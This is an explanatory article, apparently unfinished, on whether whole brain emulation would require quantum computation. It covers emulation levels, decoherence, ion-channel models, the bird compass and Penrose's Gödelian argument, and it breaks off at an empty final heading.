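# Does brain emulation need quantum computation, and would that delay uploads?

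## What brain emulation is and what a quantum requirement would mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. The model would behave essentially as the original brain would have. An upload is an emulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody has made one. Most plans assume that an ordinary digital computer could run an upload if it were large enough. A minority of physicists and neuroscientists disagree. Some think the brain depends on quantum processes that ordinary computers handle badly, and a few think it depends on physics that no computer of any kind could reproduce.

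### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, set out much of the vocabulary the field still uses. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outward behavior, from an emulation, which also matches the internal chain of cause and effect at a chosen level of description.

In their notation, a brain has a state x(t), receives inputs I and changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it starts in a closely matching state and then gives the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

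*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for any brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then does something the original might have done. This matters for the quantum question because an emulation that meets the weaker standard doesn't have to reproduce every random molecular event,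 only events of the right kind at the right rate.

The roadmap also ranks its criteria for success. The lowest three are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. The next three are a model that shows generic brain activity such as slow-wave sleep, a model with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and a model that keeps most of one individual's memories and skills, which is roughly what an upload has to be. The top three are that the copy can fill the person's social role, that it has conscious experience, and that it is the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set those three aside as too hard to test.

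### What an emulation project has to do

Brain emulation requires three capabilities. The first is scanning, which in most current proposals means chemically preserving a dead brain, slicing it very thin and imaging the slices. The second is interpretation, in which software traces the cells through the images, finds their connections and estimates the strength of each connection. The third is running the model, which requires memory, processing power, fast links between processors, and a simulated or robotic body.

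Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently. They count recording activity in living brains as a separate capability, because researchers have so far been unable to work out how the cells behave from structure alone. Under either division, a brain that relies on quantum effects could make every stage harder, not just the choice of computer.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute. A neuron is a cell that collects signals on its branches and, when its voltage passes a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. Usually the first cell releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that opens tiny pores (ion channels) in the second. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses.

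A microtubule is a hollow tube about 25 nanometres wide, made of a protein called tubulin. It is part of the cell's internal skeleton, and it helps hold the cell's shape and serves as a track for moving cargo. Neurons contain many microtubules, but so do other cells. Standard models of neural activity leave microtubules out.

### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom describe how much of this a model might have to keep using a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level keeps everything in the previous one and adds more detail.

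| Level | What the model keeps |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes of individual neurons, changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, ion channels and ion concentrations |
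| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those structures sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

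The computing power a model needs rises steeply down the table. Models higher up need less power but far more understanding, since the modeller has to know what a brain region computes before replacing it with a summary.

An informal poll at the 2007 workshop seemed to show a consensus that emulation would need level 4 to 6, somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Nobody in the reported results asked for level 11. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain and that a full account would probably need level 6 or deeper. The poll is weak evidence about the brain, but it shows what the people planning emulation had in mind.

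Existing models are at the less detailed end of that range. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fruit fly model with about 140,000 simple spiking neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, which makes it roughly a level 4 model. It steers a virtual body that walks, grooms and feeds. But separately trained controllers move the legs, and learning and hormones are mostly missing, so the company does not treat it as proof that a wiring diagram is enough.

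The target for a good emulation is somewhat deeper. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* calls for neurons with many electrical compartments and for interacting systems of chemical modulators, which is about level 5 with some of level 6. We don't yet know whether that is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which details are necessary is a strictly empirical question.

### Scale separation

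Any plan that models the brain at a coarser level than atoms relies on scale separation, which means that processes at a small scale can be replaced by a summary without changing what happens at a larger one. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Vast numbers of atoms inside it interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a physicist can predict how the beam's patterns of light grow and decay from equations that describe only those patterns. Turbulence lacks this separation. Small eddies keep feeding into large ones, so predicting the large flow requires simulating the small one.

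Nobody has shown at which scale, if any, the brain can be simulated without modelling the finer detail beneath it. That scale might be the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace all the underlying chemistry. It might be lower, where a simulation could track concentrations instead of individual molecules. Experimenters have changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances do sometimes affect behaviour, which is some reason for caution about leaving detail out. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no such scale existed.

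In practical terms, the dispute over quantum brains is about whether a chemical description of the brain is enough to emulate it. The description is not enough if quantum states carry information that it leaves out and that later affects which neurons fire.

### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

A superposition is a quantum state that combines alternatives that exclude each other in everyday physics. The simplest system that can be in a superposition is a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006) gives its general state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the superposition. So nobody can get more than one bit out of a single qubit, even though α and β can take infinitely many values.

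Parts of a system are entangled when they share a state that cannot be fully described by describing each part separately. For example, two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 have no definite values of their own, but if measuring one gives 0, measuring the other will too. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of zeros and ones.

Superpositions are fragile. Contact with surrounding molecules, heat or light spreads the entanglement outwards, and the system then behaves as if it were in one alternative or the other. Physicists call this decoherence, and the decoherence time is how long the superposition lasts. A quantum computation has to finish well within that time or correct its errors as it goes. Much of the argument is about the decoherence time in the brain, because the brain is warm, wet and crowded.

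### Faster, but not more powerful in principle

A quantum computer manipulates qubits so that the contributions of wrong answers tend to cancel and those of right answers add up. A measurement returns only one result, so the computer cannot simply try every answer at once and pick the best. For some problems the gain is large. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers that is far faster than any known classical one. Lov Grover's 1996 search method finds an entry in an unsorted list of n items in about √n steps, or roughly a thousand for a list of a million. Grover's advantage is provable, but the encyclopedia's entry, as revised in 2024, reported no proof that quantum computers are superior in general.

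A classical computer, which computes without superposition or entanglement, can in principle solve any problem that a quantum computer can. It can store the 2ⁿ numbers that describe n qubits and update them at each step, to any desired precision. But the list of numbers soon becomes too large to store. At ordinary precision, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold, while 50 qubits take 18 million gigabytes. For 300 qubits, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

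No computer, classical or quantum, can solve an uncomputable problem, however much time and memory it has. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Uncomputable problems must exist because all programs fit in a numbered list, while the functions on whole numbers are too numerous for any such list, even an infinite one, so some functions have no program that computes them.

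The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute any function that a physical system can. It is not a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions possible exceptions, such as a special starting condition for the wave equation and an exotic solution to Einstein's equations, but calls them somewhat contrived. Sandberg and Bostrom make a slightly weaker assumption, that brain activity is computable or that any uncomputable part of it makes no difference to behaviour.

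### Five claims about the quantum brain

People who say that the brain is quantum can mean at least five different things.

1. The brain is quantum only in the sense that all chemistry is. Quantum mechanics determines the shapes of proteins and how readily ion channels open, but a modeller can measure the resulting rates and enter them as ordinary numbers, with a random number generator for the noise. This calls for a classical computer, running a model at perhaps level 4 to 6.

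2. Microtubules process information, but classically. Tubulin molecules would switch between states and pass signals along the tube, adding a layer of computation inside each neuron. This calls for a much larger classical computer, running a model that reaches down to about level 8 or below.

3. The brain gains from real quantum computation. Superposition and entanglement would last long enough somewhere in the brain to do useful work that classical processes could not do as efficiently. This calls for a quantum computer, unless the entangled groups are small enough for a classical one to track.

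4. The brain uses uncomputable physics. Some process in it would give results that no algorithm can produce, and those results would affect what a person thinks and says. This calls for a device that contains the same physical process, since neither a classical nor a quantum computer could imitate it.

5. Quantum states are needed for consciousness but not for behaviour. This calls for only a classical computer if the aim is an upload that talks and acts like the original, and for hardware that physically has the right quantum states if the upload is also to have experiences.

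The exception in claim 3 matters because the computation needed for classical simulation depends much more on how many qubits are entangled together than on how many there are in total. Simulating a billion separate groups of ten qubits that exchange only classical signals takes about a trillion numbers, which fit easily in the memory of a large computing cluster. Simulating a single entangled group of 300 is infeasible. Evidence that some molecule in the brain holds an entangled state would therefore not settle whether emulation needs a quantum computer until someone knew how far the entanglement spreads.

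Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next. A quantum effect in a brain protein is what we would expect if claim 1 were true. It would support claim 3 only if it lasted and changed the timing of neural firing in a way that a table of measured rates could not capture. Even a brain full of qubits would not support claim 4, because quantum computers, like classical ones, cannot compute uncomputable functions.

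The best-known quantum theory of mind, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, combines claims 3 and 4, which is one reason people confuse the two. Sandberg and Bostrom, who rated quantum computation "very unlikely" to be needed, thought that simulating every particle in the brain would plausibly work even if quantum theories of mind were right. That is a fair reply to claim 3, though the simulation would need an enormous amount of computing power. It doesn't answer claim 4, because such a simulation is still a computation.

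## The view that classical models of neurons are enough

Most neuroscientists hold some version of claim 1, that the brain is quantum only in the sense that all chemistry is.

In a much-cited paper, *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (2006), the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp argued that brains obey quantum mechanics but do not seem to exploit its special features. A later critic, Jedlicka (2017), quotes the core of their argument in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*. Neurons communicate by spiking and by releasing neurotransmitter across synapses. Both processes involve thousands of ions or molecules, coupled by diffusion or by a voltage that extends over tens of micrometres of membrane. This coupling destroys any superposition, so a neuron either spikes at a given moment or doesn't, and the signals between neurons carry only classical information.

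If spikes and synapses are classical, they could not spread entanglement from one neuron to the next, so a quantum computation would have to stay within single cells or spread between them by another route. Its result would also have to affect when a cell fires. Theorists have proposed ways for this to happen, but nobody has demonstrated one.

Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, compare the question to bird flight. Atomic bonds hold a feather together, but an engineer can explain flight by the wing's shape and stiffness without mentioning the bonds. Similarly, a digital computer's transistors depend on quantum effects, but its designers work hard to keep those effects out of the logic.

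They also argue from timing. Recording a neuron's spikes to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in them, because synapses release transmitter unreliably and spikes arrive with some jitter. The fastest known systems, such as the barn owl's hearing, are precise to microseconds. Published estimates of how long superpositions last in neurons are millions of times shorter than a microsecond, although defenders of quantum theories dispute them. However, the argument has a gap, because a brief quantum process can leave behind a lasting chemical product that neurons can respond to. The magnetic compass of birds, discussed below, probably works this way.

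They also argue that nothing the brain does seems to need a quantum computer. People are bad at factoring large numbers, which is the kind of task where quantum computers excel. An algorithm that scales better can also be slower on small problems. Litt and colleagues give the example of a method that takes 9000 × n⁷ steps for a problem of size n and another that takes 2ⁿ. The second method's step count grows far more quickly with n, but it is faster for every size from 2 to 53. Penrose thinks some mental ability does need new physics, and argues that human mathematical understanding cannot be computed at all.

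Even if the brain doesn't need quantum computation, it could still use it, as Litt and colleagues acknowledge. But the lack of need puts the burden of proof on those who believe it does. Koch remains sceptical, but the Allen Institute, where he works, says he is now collaborating with Google Quantum AI on experiments that look for a quantum role in consciousness.

### The 2008 likelihood table

Sandberg and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in their roadmap. They found plenty of classical parts in the brain that could do the computing, but no evidence of quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry and no mental phenomenon that classical computation seemed unable to explain. They listed thirteen features that a simple model of neurons and synapses might leave out, and rated how likely an emulation was to need each one.

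| Needed for emulation? | Feature | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Short-term changes in synapses; undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators; undiscovered ion channels | Minor |
| Likely | Spinal cord | Minor |
| Somewhat likely | Signals that diffuse through the fluid between cells; the body's chemistry; new neurons and changing branches | Medium |
| Possible | Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Minor |
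| Possible | Direct electrical influence between neighbouring neurons | Medium |
| Very unlikely | The brain's exact activity at the moment of scanning | Profound |
| Very unlikely | Quantum computation | Profound |
| Very unlikely | Analog computation | Profound |
| Very unlikely | True randomness | Medium to profound |

The roadmap calls these informal estimates and gives no probabilities, so "very unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. The difference would matter for a project as large as emulation, because the quantum row combines a low likelihood with some of the worst consequences in the table. A need for quantum computation would rule out both ordinary computers and the scanning methods conceived by 2008.

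The table also shows how much classical biology was missing from models at the time. By 2008, researchers had identified about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which adjust how neurons respond, and the count was still rising. If glia process information in fine detail, an emulation would need at least ten times the storage.

### How a classical model handles an ion channel

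Ion channels are a good test of the classical view because quantum mechanics governs them and they control when a neuron fires. A channel is a protein that flips between two shapes, one with its pore closed and one with it open. Quantum mechanics sets the energy of each shape and the height of the barrier between them, and therefore how often the jostling of nearby molecules pushes the protein from one shape to the other.

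A modeller does not have to calculate any of this. Experimenters can seal a fine glass pipette against a patch of membrane, hold the voltage steady and record the current through a single channel. The current jumps between two values as the pore opens and closes. After enough jumps they know the opening rate α and the closing rate β at that voltage, and they repeat the measurement at others. If p is the fraction of channels that are open, then

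dp/dt = α(1 − p) − βp

Suppose channels open at a rate α of 0.2 per millisecond and close at a rate β of 0.3 per millisecond. The open fraction then settles at α/(α + β), or 40%, with a time constant of 1/(α + β), or 2 milliseconds. The two measured rates already include the effects of quantum mechanics. Real channels often have several closed states, so the modeller adds a rate for each transition. In one of the large cortex models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the builders adjusted the density of each kind of channel until the model neurons matched voltage recordings from the bodies and branches of real neurons.

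The equation describes the average fraction of open channels, but the actual fraction can differ substantially from it when there are few channels. For N channels, the open fraction fluctuates by about √(p(1 − p)/N). In the example above, that is half a percentage point for 10,000 channels but nearly five points for 100. When there are few channels, the model can simulate each one separately. In a time step of 0.01 milliseconds, a closed channel has a 0.2% chance of opening, so the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and opens the channel if the number is below 0.002.

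This method assumes that a channel's next state depends only on its present state and the voltage, and that channels at the same voltage otherwise act independently. A channel with memory of its past breaks the first assumption, but extra states can usually represent that memory. Tegmark (2000), in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, discusses a proposal that accurate models of neural noise might need quantum corrections of roughly this sort, and concludes that such corrections would not make the brain's computation quantum.

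Entanglement would break the second assumption. If two channels were entangled, separate random draws could give the wrong pattern of joint openings. The modeller could measure the pair together and put their joint rates into the model, but this works only for small entangled groups. Nobody has found even an entangled pair of channels in a neuron.

### Noise and randomness

The random-looking numbers in such a model usually come from a formula, and anyone who knows the formula and its starting value can reproduce them. Quantum events are, on most interpretations of quantum mechanics, unpredictable even in principle. Could a brain depend on this difference?

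The roadmap acknowledges that randomness matters in neurons. Some steps in switching on genes or changing synapses involve so few molecules that a single chance encounter can decide the outcome. Noise can also help by pushing an otherwise undetectable signal over a cell's threshold. But these effects depend on the noise's strength and how it varies over time, and a formula that generates random-looking numbers can reproduce both, as long as the sequence doesn't repeat too soon.

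The pseudorandom numbers used in a classical brain model need not repeat. A model that drew one number for each of 100 trillion synapses every millisecond for a century would use about 3 × 10²⁶ numbers. Common generators produce far more than that before they repeat.

Mathematicians don't know whether any practical pseudorandom number generator is indistinguishable from true randomness to every efficient test, as a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*. Another commenter replies that nobody has described a way of thinking that needs quantum randomness rather than ordinary thermal noise. A good generator would make an upload go wrong only if its neurons were sensitive to patterns that cryptographers' tests miss. If that were a concern, engineers could attach a device that produces random numbers from a quantum process. Such devices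 already exist, and they are not quantum computers. The one exception in the roadmap is that the brain's apparent noise might contain hidden information, in which case no random number generator would help.

Because of noise, a digital computer also doesn't need to reproduce the brain's analog voltages exactly. A 16-bit number divides a neuron's voltage range of roughly 100 millivolts into steps of about 1.5 microvolts. Background noise in brain recordings is tens of microvolts, so the rounding error is much smaller than the noise.

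Jedlicka objects that this view assumes quantum fluctuations average out, which they may not do in a chaotic system. Networks of neurons produce avalanches of activity in which one cell occasionally sets off many others. If a quantum event determines whether a channel opens, and the channel determines whether a neuron fires, the event could eventually affect a decision. Koch has conceded that this cannot be ruled out. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, goes further in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*. Computer engineers shield each bit from microscopic randomness, but nothing in the brain does this, so he concludes that emulation on a classical computer seems impossible.

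The conclusion is right if emulation means predicting exactly what a person will do. The roadmap's weaker standard requires only that an upload do things the person might have done. Similarly, a climate model can be useful if it gets the number of winter storms right without predicting their dates. Jedlicka quotes the psychiatrist and physicist Jeffrey Satinover, who argues that quantum events influence the brain "not by producing classically impossible solutions" but by affecting which possible solution occurs. A random number generator can also make that kind of selection.

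### The magnetic compass of birds

Migrating birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, and the leading explanation depends on a quantum state that survives in warm living tissue. This is the best-supported case of a quantum effect changing an animal's behaviour.

The process starts in a protein called cryptochrome, in the bird's retina. Blue or green light moves an electron from one molecule to another. The two molecules then each have an unpaired electron, and chemists call them a radical pair. Every electron has a spin, which makes it act like a tiny magnet. The two spins begin in opposition, in an entangled state called the singlet:

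(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

The magnetism of nearby atomic nuclei switches the pair back and forth between the singlet state and the triplet states, in which the spins are aligned. The Earth's magnetic field alters how often it switches. A pair that reacts as a singlet returns the protein to its original form, while one that reacts as a triplet forms a different product. The balance between the two products therefore depends on the field, and neurons in the retina can detect that balance.

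Heninger's *Whole Bird Emulation Requires Quantum Mechanics* (2023) cites two correct predictions of the theory. The first was that birds' eyes would contain cryptochromes, which biologists already knew of elsewhere, or a similar pigment. The second was that weak magnetic fields oscillating between 1 and 100 million times a second would disturb the spins, and such fields do disrupt birds' navigation. *The quantum nature of bird migration*, by researchers in the field, says the evidence suggests a quantum compass, but that more than 50 years of work have not shown exactly how birds use magnetic information.

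In an essay he labelled "written for engagement", Heninger argues that the compass greatly raises the resolution needed to emulate at least part of a bird. A model with no detail finer than cells or proteins would leave out the spins and get the bird's route wrong.

But a model can leave out the spins if it includes how much of each product forms at a given field strength and direction. A researcher can measure that relationship, or calculate it once, and store it as a table. Any laptop can do the calculation, because two electron spins take four numbers to describe and adding ten simple nuclei raises the total to only 4,096. Heninger himself says that once the amounts of the two products are known, modeling the rest of the bird probably requires no quantum mechanics. A reader of the essay suggested simply inserting a compass into the model. So a fitted function captures this effect, much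 as fitted rates capture the behavior of an ion channel.

Heninger also argues that if one part of a bird needs quantum mechanics, other parts are more likely to need it too, and that biologists would probably have missed any more complicated cases because the simplest effects are the easiest to find. In comments at AI Impacts, he adds that such cases could take a lot of computation to simulate. Solving the basic quantum equation directly requires a grid whose number of points grows as the size of the system to the power 3N, where N is the number of particles, and the best solvers he knows of can handle two particles. He grants that the brain is far simpler than an arbitrary quantum system of 10²⁵ atoms, but doubts that it is as simple as two particles.

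The first argument has some merit, because before the work on birds, many physicists would have said that a warm cell could not keep a useful quantum state. But the birds' compass senses a very weak magnetic field, and a neuron deep in the brain has no obvious reason to be that sensitive. The second argument explains why a complicated quantum effect might have gone unnoticed, but it gives no reason to think there is one. The computing requirement in Heninger's formula applies when every particle's position has to be tracked in full quantum detail, which is sometimes unnecessary, as with the compass.

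### Photosynthesis

Photosynthesis used to be the other main example. In 2007 Gregory Engel and colleagues cooled a pigment complex from green sulphur bacteria to 77 kelvin, fired very short laser pulses at it, and saw the signal oscillate for more than 660 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). They took this as a sign that energy moved through the complex as a wave, in a superposition across several pigments. In 2017 Jedlicka reported the stronger idea that the pigments carry out an efficient quantum algorithm to find the fastest route.

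Later work has cast doubt on that reading. In 2017, Hong-Guang Duan and colleagues studied the same complex at room temperature and found that superpositions of the pigments' electronic states lasted only about 60 femtoseconds. Jianshu Cao and colleagues reviewed the field in *Quantum biology revisited* (2020) and concluded that these superpositions are too brief to matter for energy transfer. They attributed the long-lasting oscillations to molecular vibrations set off by the laser pulses.

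Quantum mechanics still explains how the pigments absorb light and why a few neighbouring pigments can share an excitation. But a model can treat the excitation's movement from there as a series of hops with measured rates. Photosynthesis therefore no longer offers a good precedent for quantum computation in living cells. The reappraisal doesn't affect the bird compass, which is a separate case.

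### What current classical models can do

The best evidence so far that classical models are enough comes from a fruit fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Eon Systems' virtual fly builds on this model. It combines the fly's wiring diagram, a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and the same simple spiking rule for every neuron. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They tested some of its predictions by activating the same neurons in live flies.

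The result supports classical models because Shiu's team built the model from measured parts and did not train it to feed. With enough adjustable parameters, a model can learn to imitate almost any behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. A model built from measured parts is much less likely to reproduce a behaviour if it leaves out a mechanism the behaviour depends on. Feeding and grooming are simple reflexes, though, so the result may not extend to more complex behaviour.

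Models of mammal brains are more detailed but have shown less. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The simulation divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and tracks the voltage and the flow of ions in each. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The institute's video shows the cortex at rest. The model's connections do not change with experience, it leaves out neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told the news site GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

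By September 2026, a simulation had matched the human brain's number of neurons and estimated number of synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. An earlier model had as many neurons but about half as many synapses. The new simulation is still not close to an upload, because it has a human brain's rough layout but lacks the particular connections that would hold a person's memories. Its wiring comes from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows the large fibre tracts but not individual synapses. To save memory, the software can regenerate synapses from a formula when it needs them instead of storing them.

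So the main obstacle is now the missing measurements rather than computing power for simple spiking neurons. This is also why the failures of current models don't favour quantum theories. A cortex model without learning or neuromodulators should fall short of a mouse whether the brain is classical or quantum.

Better classical models would provide evidence on whether brains need quantum computation. Jedlicka predicts that detailed classical models will fail to account for some features of thought, such as decisions that fit the mathematics of quantum probability better than that of ordinary probability. He adds that a brain could produce such decisions without using quantum physics. If a model built from measured parts learned and remembered as well as a real mouse, there would be little left for quantum computation in mouse neurons to explain. Human neurons use the same basic machinery,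 so the result would be evidence about people too. If such models kept failing even with all the known chemistry included, that would be evidence that something else was involved. The roadmap similarly says that persistent and otherwise unexplained failure would count in favour of physics beyond computation.

### The objection that the brain has no clean levels

*Is the mind a program?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a more serious problem for the classical view, and one that doesn't involve quantum mechanics. It argues that the brain may have no level of detail below which a modeller can safely ignore the rest. Engineers separate a computer's software from its hardware so that one program can run on many machines. A brain only has to run one mind, and the separation uses energy, so there was no similar pressure for it to evolve. Evolution also tends to reuse existing structures,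 which tangles the levels together.

The essay's main example is ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. A modeller would like to replace it with an average concentration, but ATP also carries signals between glial cells that affect neurons. Outside the cell, it breaks down into adenosine, which quiets neurons and makes animals sleepy. Inside the cell, it is converted into another messenger that changes how neurons respond, sometimes in less than a second. Each of these effects depends on further details, such as temperature and the state of the ion channels, and the model keeps growing as the modeller adds them.

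Commenters replied that a process can influence a neuron without being important. Leaving out the fluctuations in ATP might only remove a source of error, or change a few spikes in a network with enough redundancy to absorb them. A neglected process would refute the classical view only if it did a large share of the computing and also took a lot of computation to simulate. The essayist answered that there are many candidates, so at least one of them probably matters. That seems likely, and it's a good reason to distrust models that contain only spikes and wiring. But adding the missing process wouldn't necessarily require an infeasible amount of computation, because a modeller who finds that ATP matters can add its local concentration without adding every molecule.

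Even if the objection succeeds, it supports a more detailed classical model. ATP concentrations belong to level 6 of the Oxford scale, within the range that most participants in the 2007 workshop expected. If a model had to follow individual molecules, at level 10, emulation might require an impractical amount of computation, but a quantum computer would not be the obvious remedy, because the difficulty would come from the number of molecules and not from entanglement between them. *Everything and More*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, is similarly sceptical without appealing to quantum physics. It grants for the sake of argument that a computer could in principle reproduce every event in the brain, but questions whether a wiring diagram would be enough to reproduce a mind.

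## Penrose's argument that human understanding cannot be computed

Claim 4, that the brain uses uncomputable physics, rests mainly on an argument from mathematical logic that Penrose made in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argues that mathematicians can recognize some truths that they could not recognize if their thinking were a computation. If he is right, a mathematician's upload would lack some of the original's ability, whether it ran on a classical or a quantum computer.

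### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a computer to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers. He gave every statement and proof a number, which let him construct a statement G(F) that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G(F). If F did prove G(F), it could also prove by arithmetic that this proof exists, and so prove the negation of G(F). A consistent system cannot prove both, so F contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

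By Gödel's second theorem, F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

Penrose often uses a version of the argument about computer programs, which goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose all the programs that take a whole number as input are numbered, and let C(q, n) be the computation that program q performs on input n. Let A be a reliable test for computations that never stop, meaning that if A halts when given q and n, then C(q, n) runs forever. When both inputs are the same number n, the computation A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is one of the numbered programs, say program k. Then A(k, k) and C(k, k) are the same computation. If it halted, A would have shown that it runs forever, which is a contradiction. So it runs forever, and A can never show this, but anyone who knows that A is reliable can work it out from this argument.

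### Lucas's version and Penrose's

In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue against mechanical models of the mind. If someone proposes a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, the arithmetic that the machine can prove forms a system F. Lucas can construct G(F) and see that it is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the machine is not a model of his mind. He can do the same to any other machine. In a retrospect with the same title as the 1961 paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas explained that he preferred Gödel's theorem to Turing's simpler one because it raises questions of truth.

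The weak point is that Lucas must know that F is consistent to see that G(F) is true. Otherwise he knows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and Raatikainen, another critic, traces doubts about such arguments back to Gödel and Turing.

A machine can also take the step from F to G(F), add G(F) as an axiom, then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, recalls that Turing extended this process through a class of infinite numbers and showed that it eventually yields every true statement of the form "this program never halts". No program can choose the right route through those infinite numbers in every case, and nobody has shown that a person can.

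Penrose's argument is more careful than Lucas's.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the reasoning that mathematicians could in principle rely on.
2. Suppose that they know F to be sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so they know that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. So they can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The logic is valid, but it shows only that the first two suppositions can't both be true. Penrose himself concludes in *Shadows* that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. Most critics can accept that, but it doesn't establish claim 4, because a brain could run an algorithm whose soundness nobody can recognise.

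The logician Feferman also found technical mistakes in the book. For example, Penrose treated a stronger form of consistency as if it were a claim that a single program never halts. Feferman thought that correcting the mistakes would not make the argument better or worse.

### Could we know which system we are?

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) considers two ways mathematicians might come to know that F is sound. They might know that their own reasoning is sound and that F captures it, or they might examine F and see that it is sound without knowing that it captures their reasoning.

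The first way requires people to know which formal system they are, and they can't learn this by introspection. A brain scan might reveal it, but the scan would be new information from outside F. There is no contradiction if F and the scan results together can establish something that F alone can't. An upload that read its own source code would be in the same position.

For the second way, Penrose argues that mathematicians would find F's axioms obviously true and its rules obviously valid, since they would not rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that F might be a whole-brain simulation that takes a statement as input and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the original program. Putnam similarly objected that the program could be too long for any human to read.

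Penrose (1996) answered his reviewers in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*. He grants that an algorithm of this kind is logically possible but thinks it far-fetched. It would have to handle statements beyond the reach of standard set theory, and our remote ancestors had no use for those, so natural selection could not have favoured it. He thinks selection instead favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational.

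Penrose's evolutionary point doesn't show that human understanding can't be computed. Natural selection never favoured skill at set theory, but it never favoured reading or chess either, and people learn both with abilities that evolved for other purposes. A general ability to reason could extend to set theory in the same way, whether or not that ability is computable.

### The argument from "I am F"

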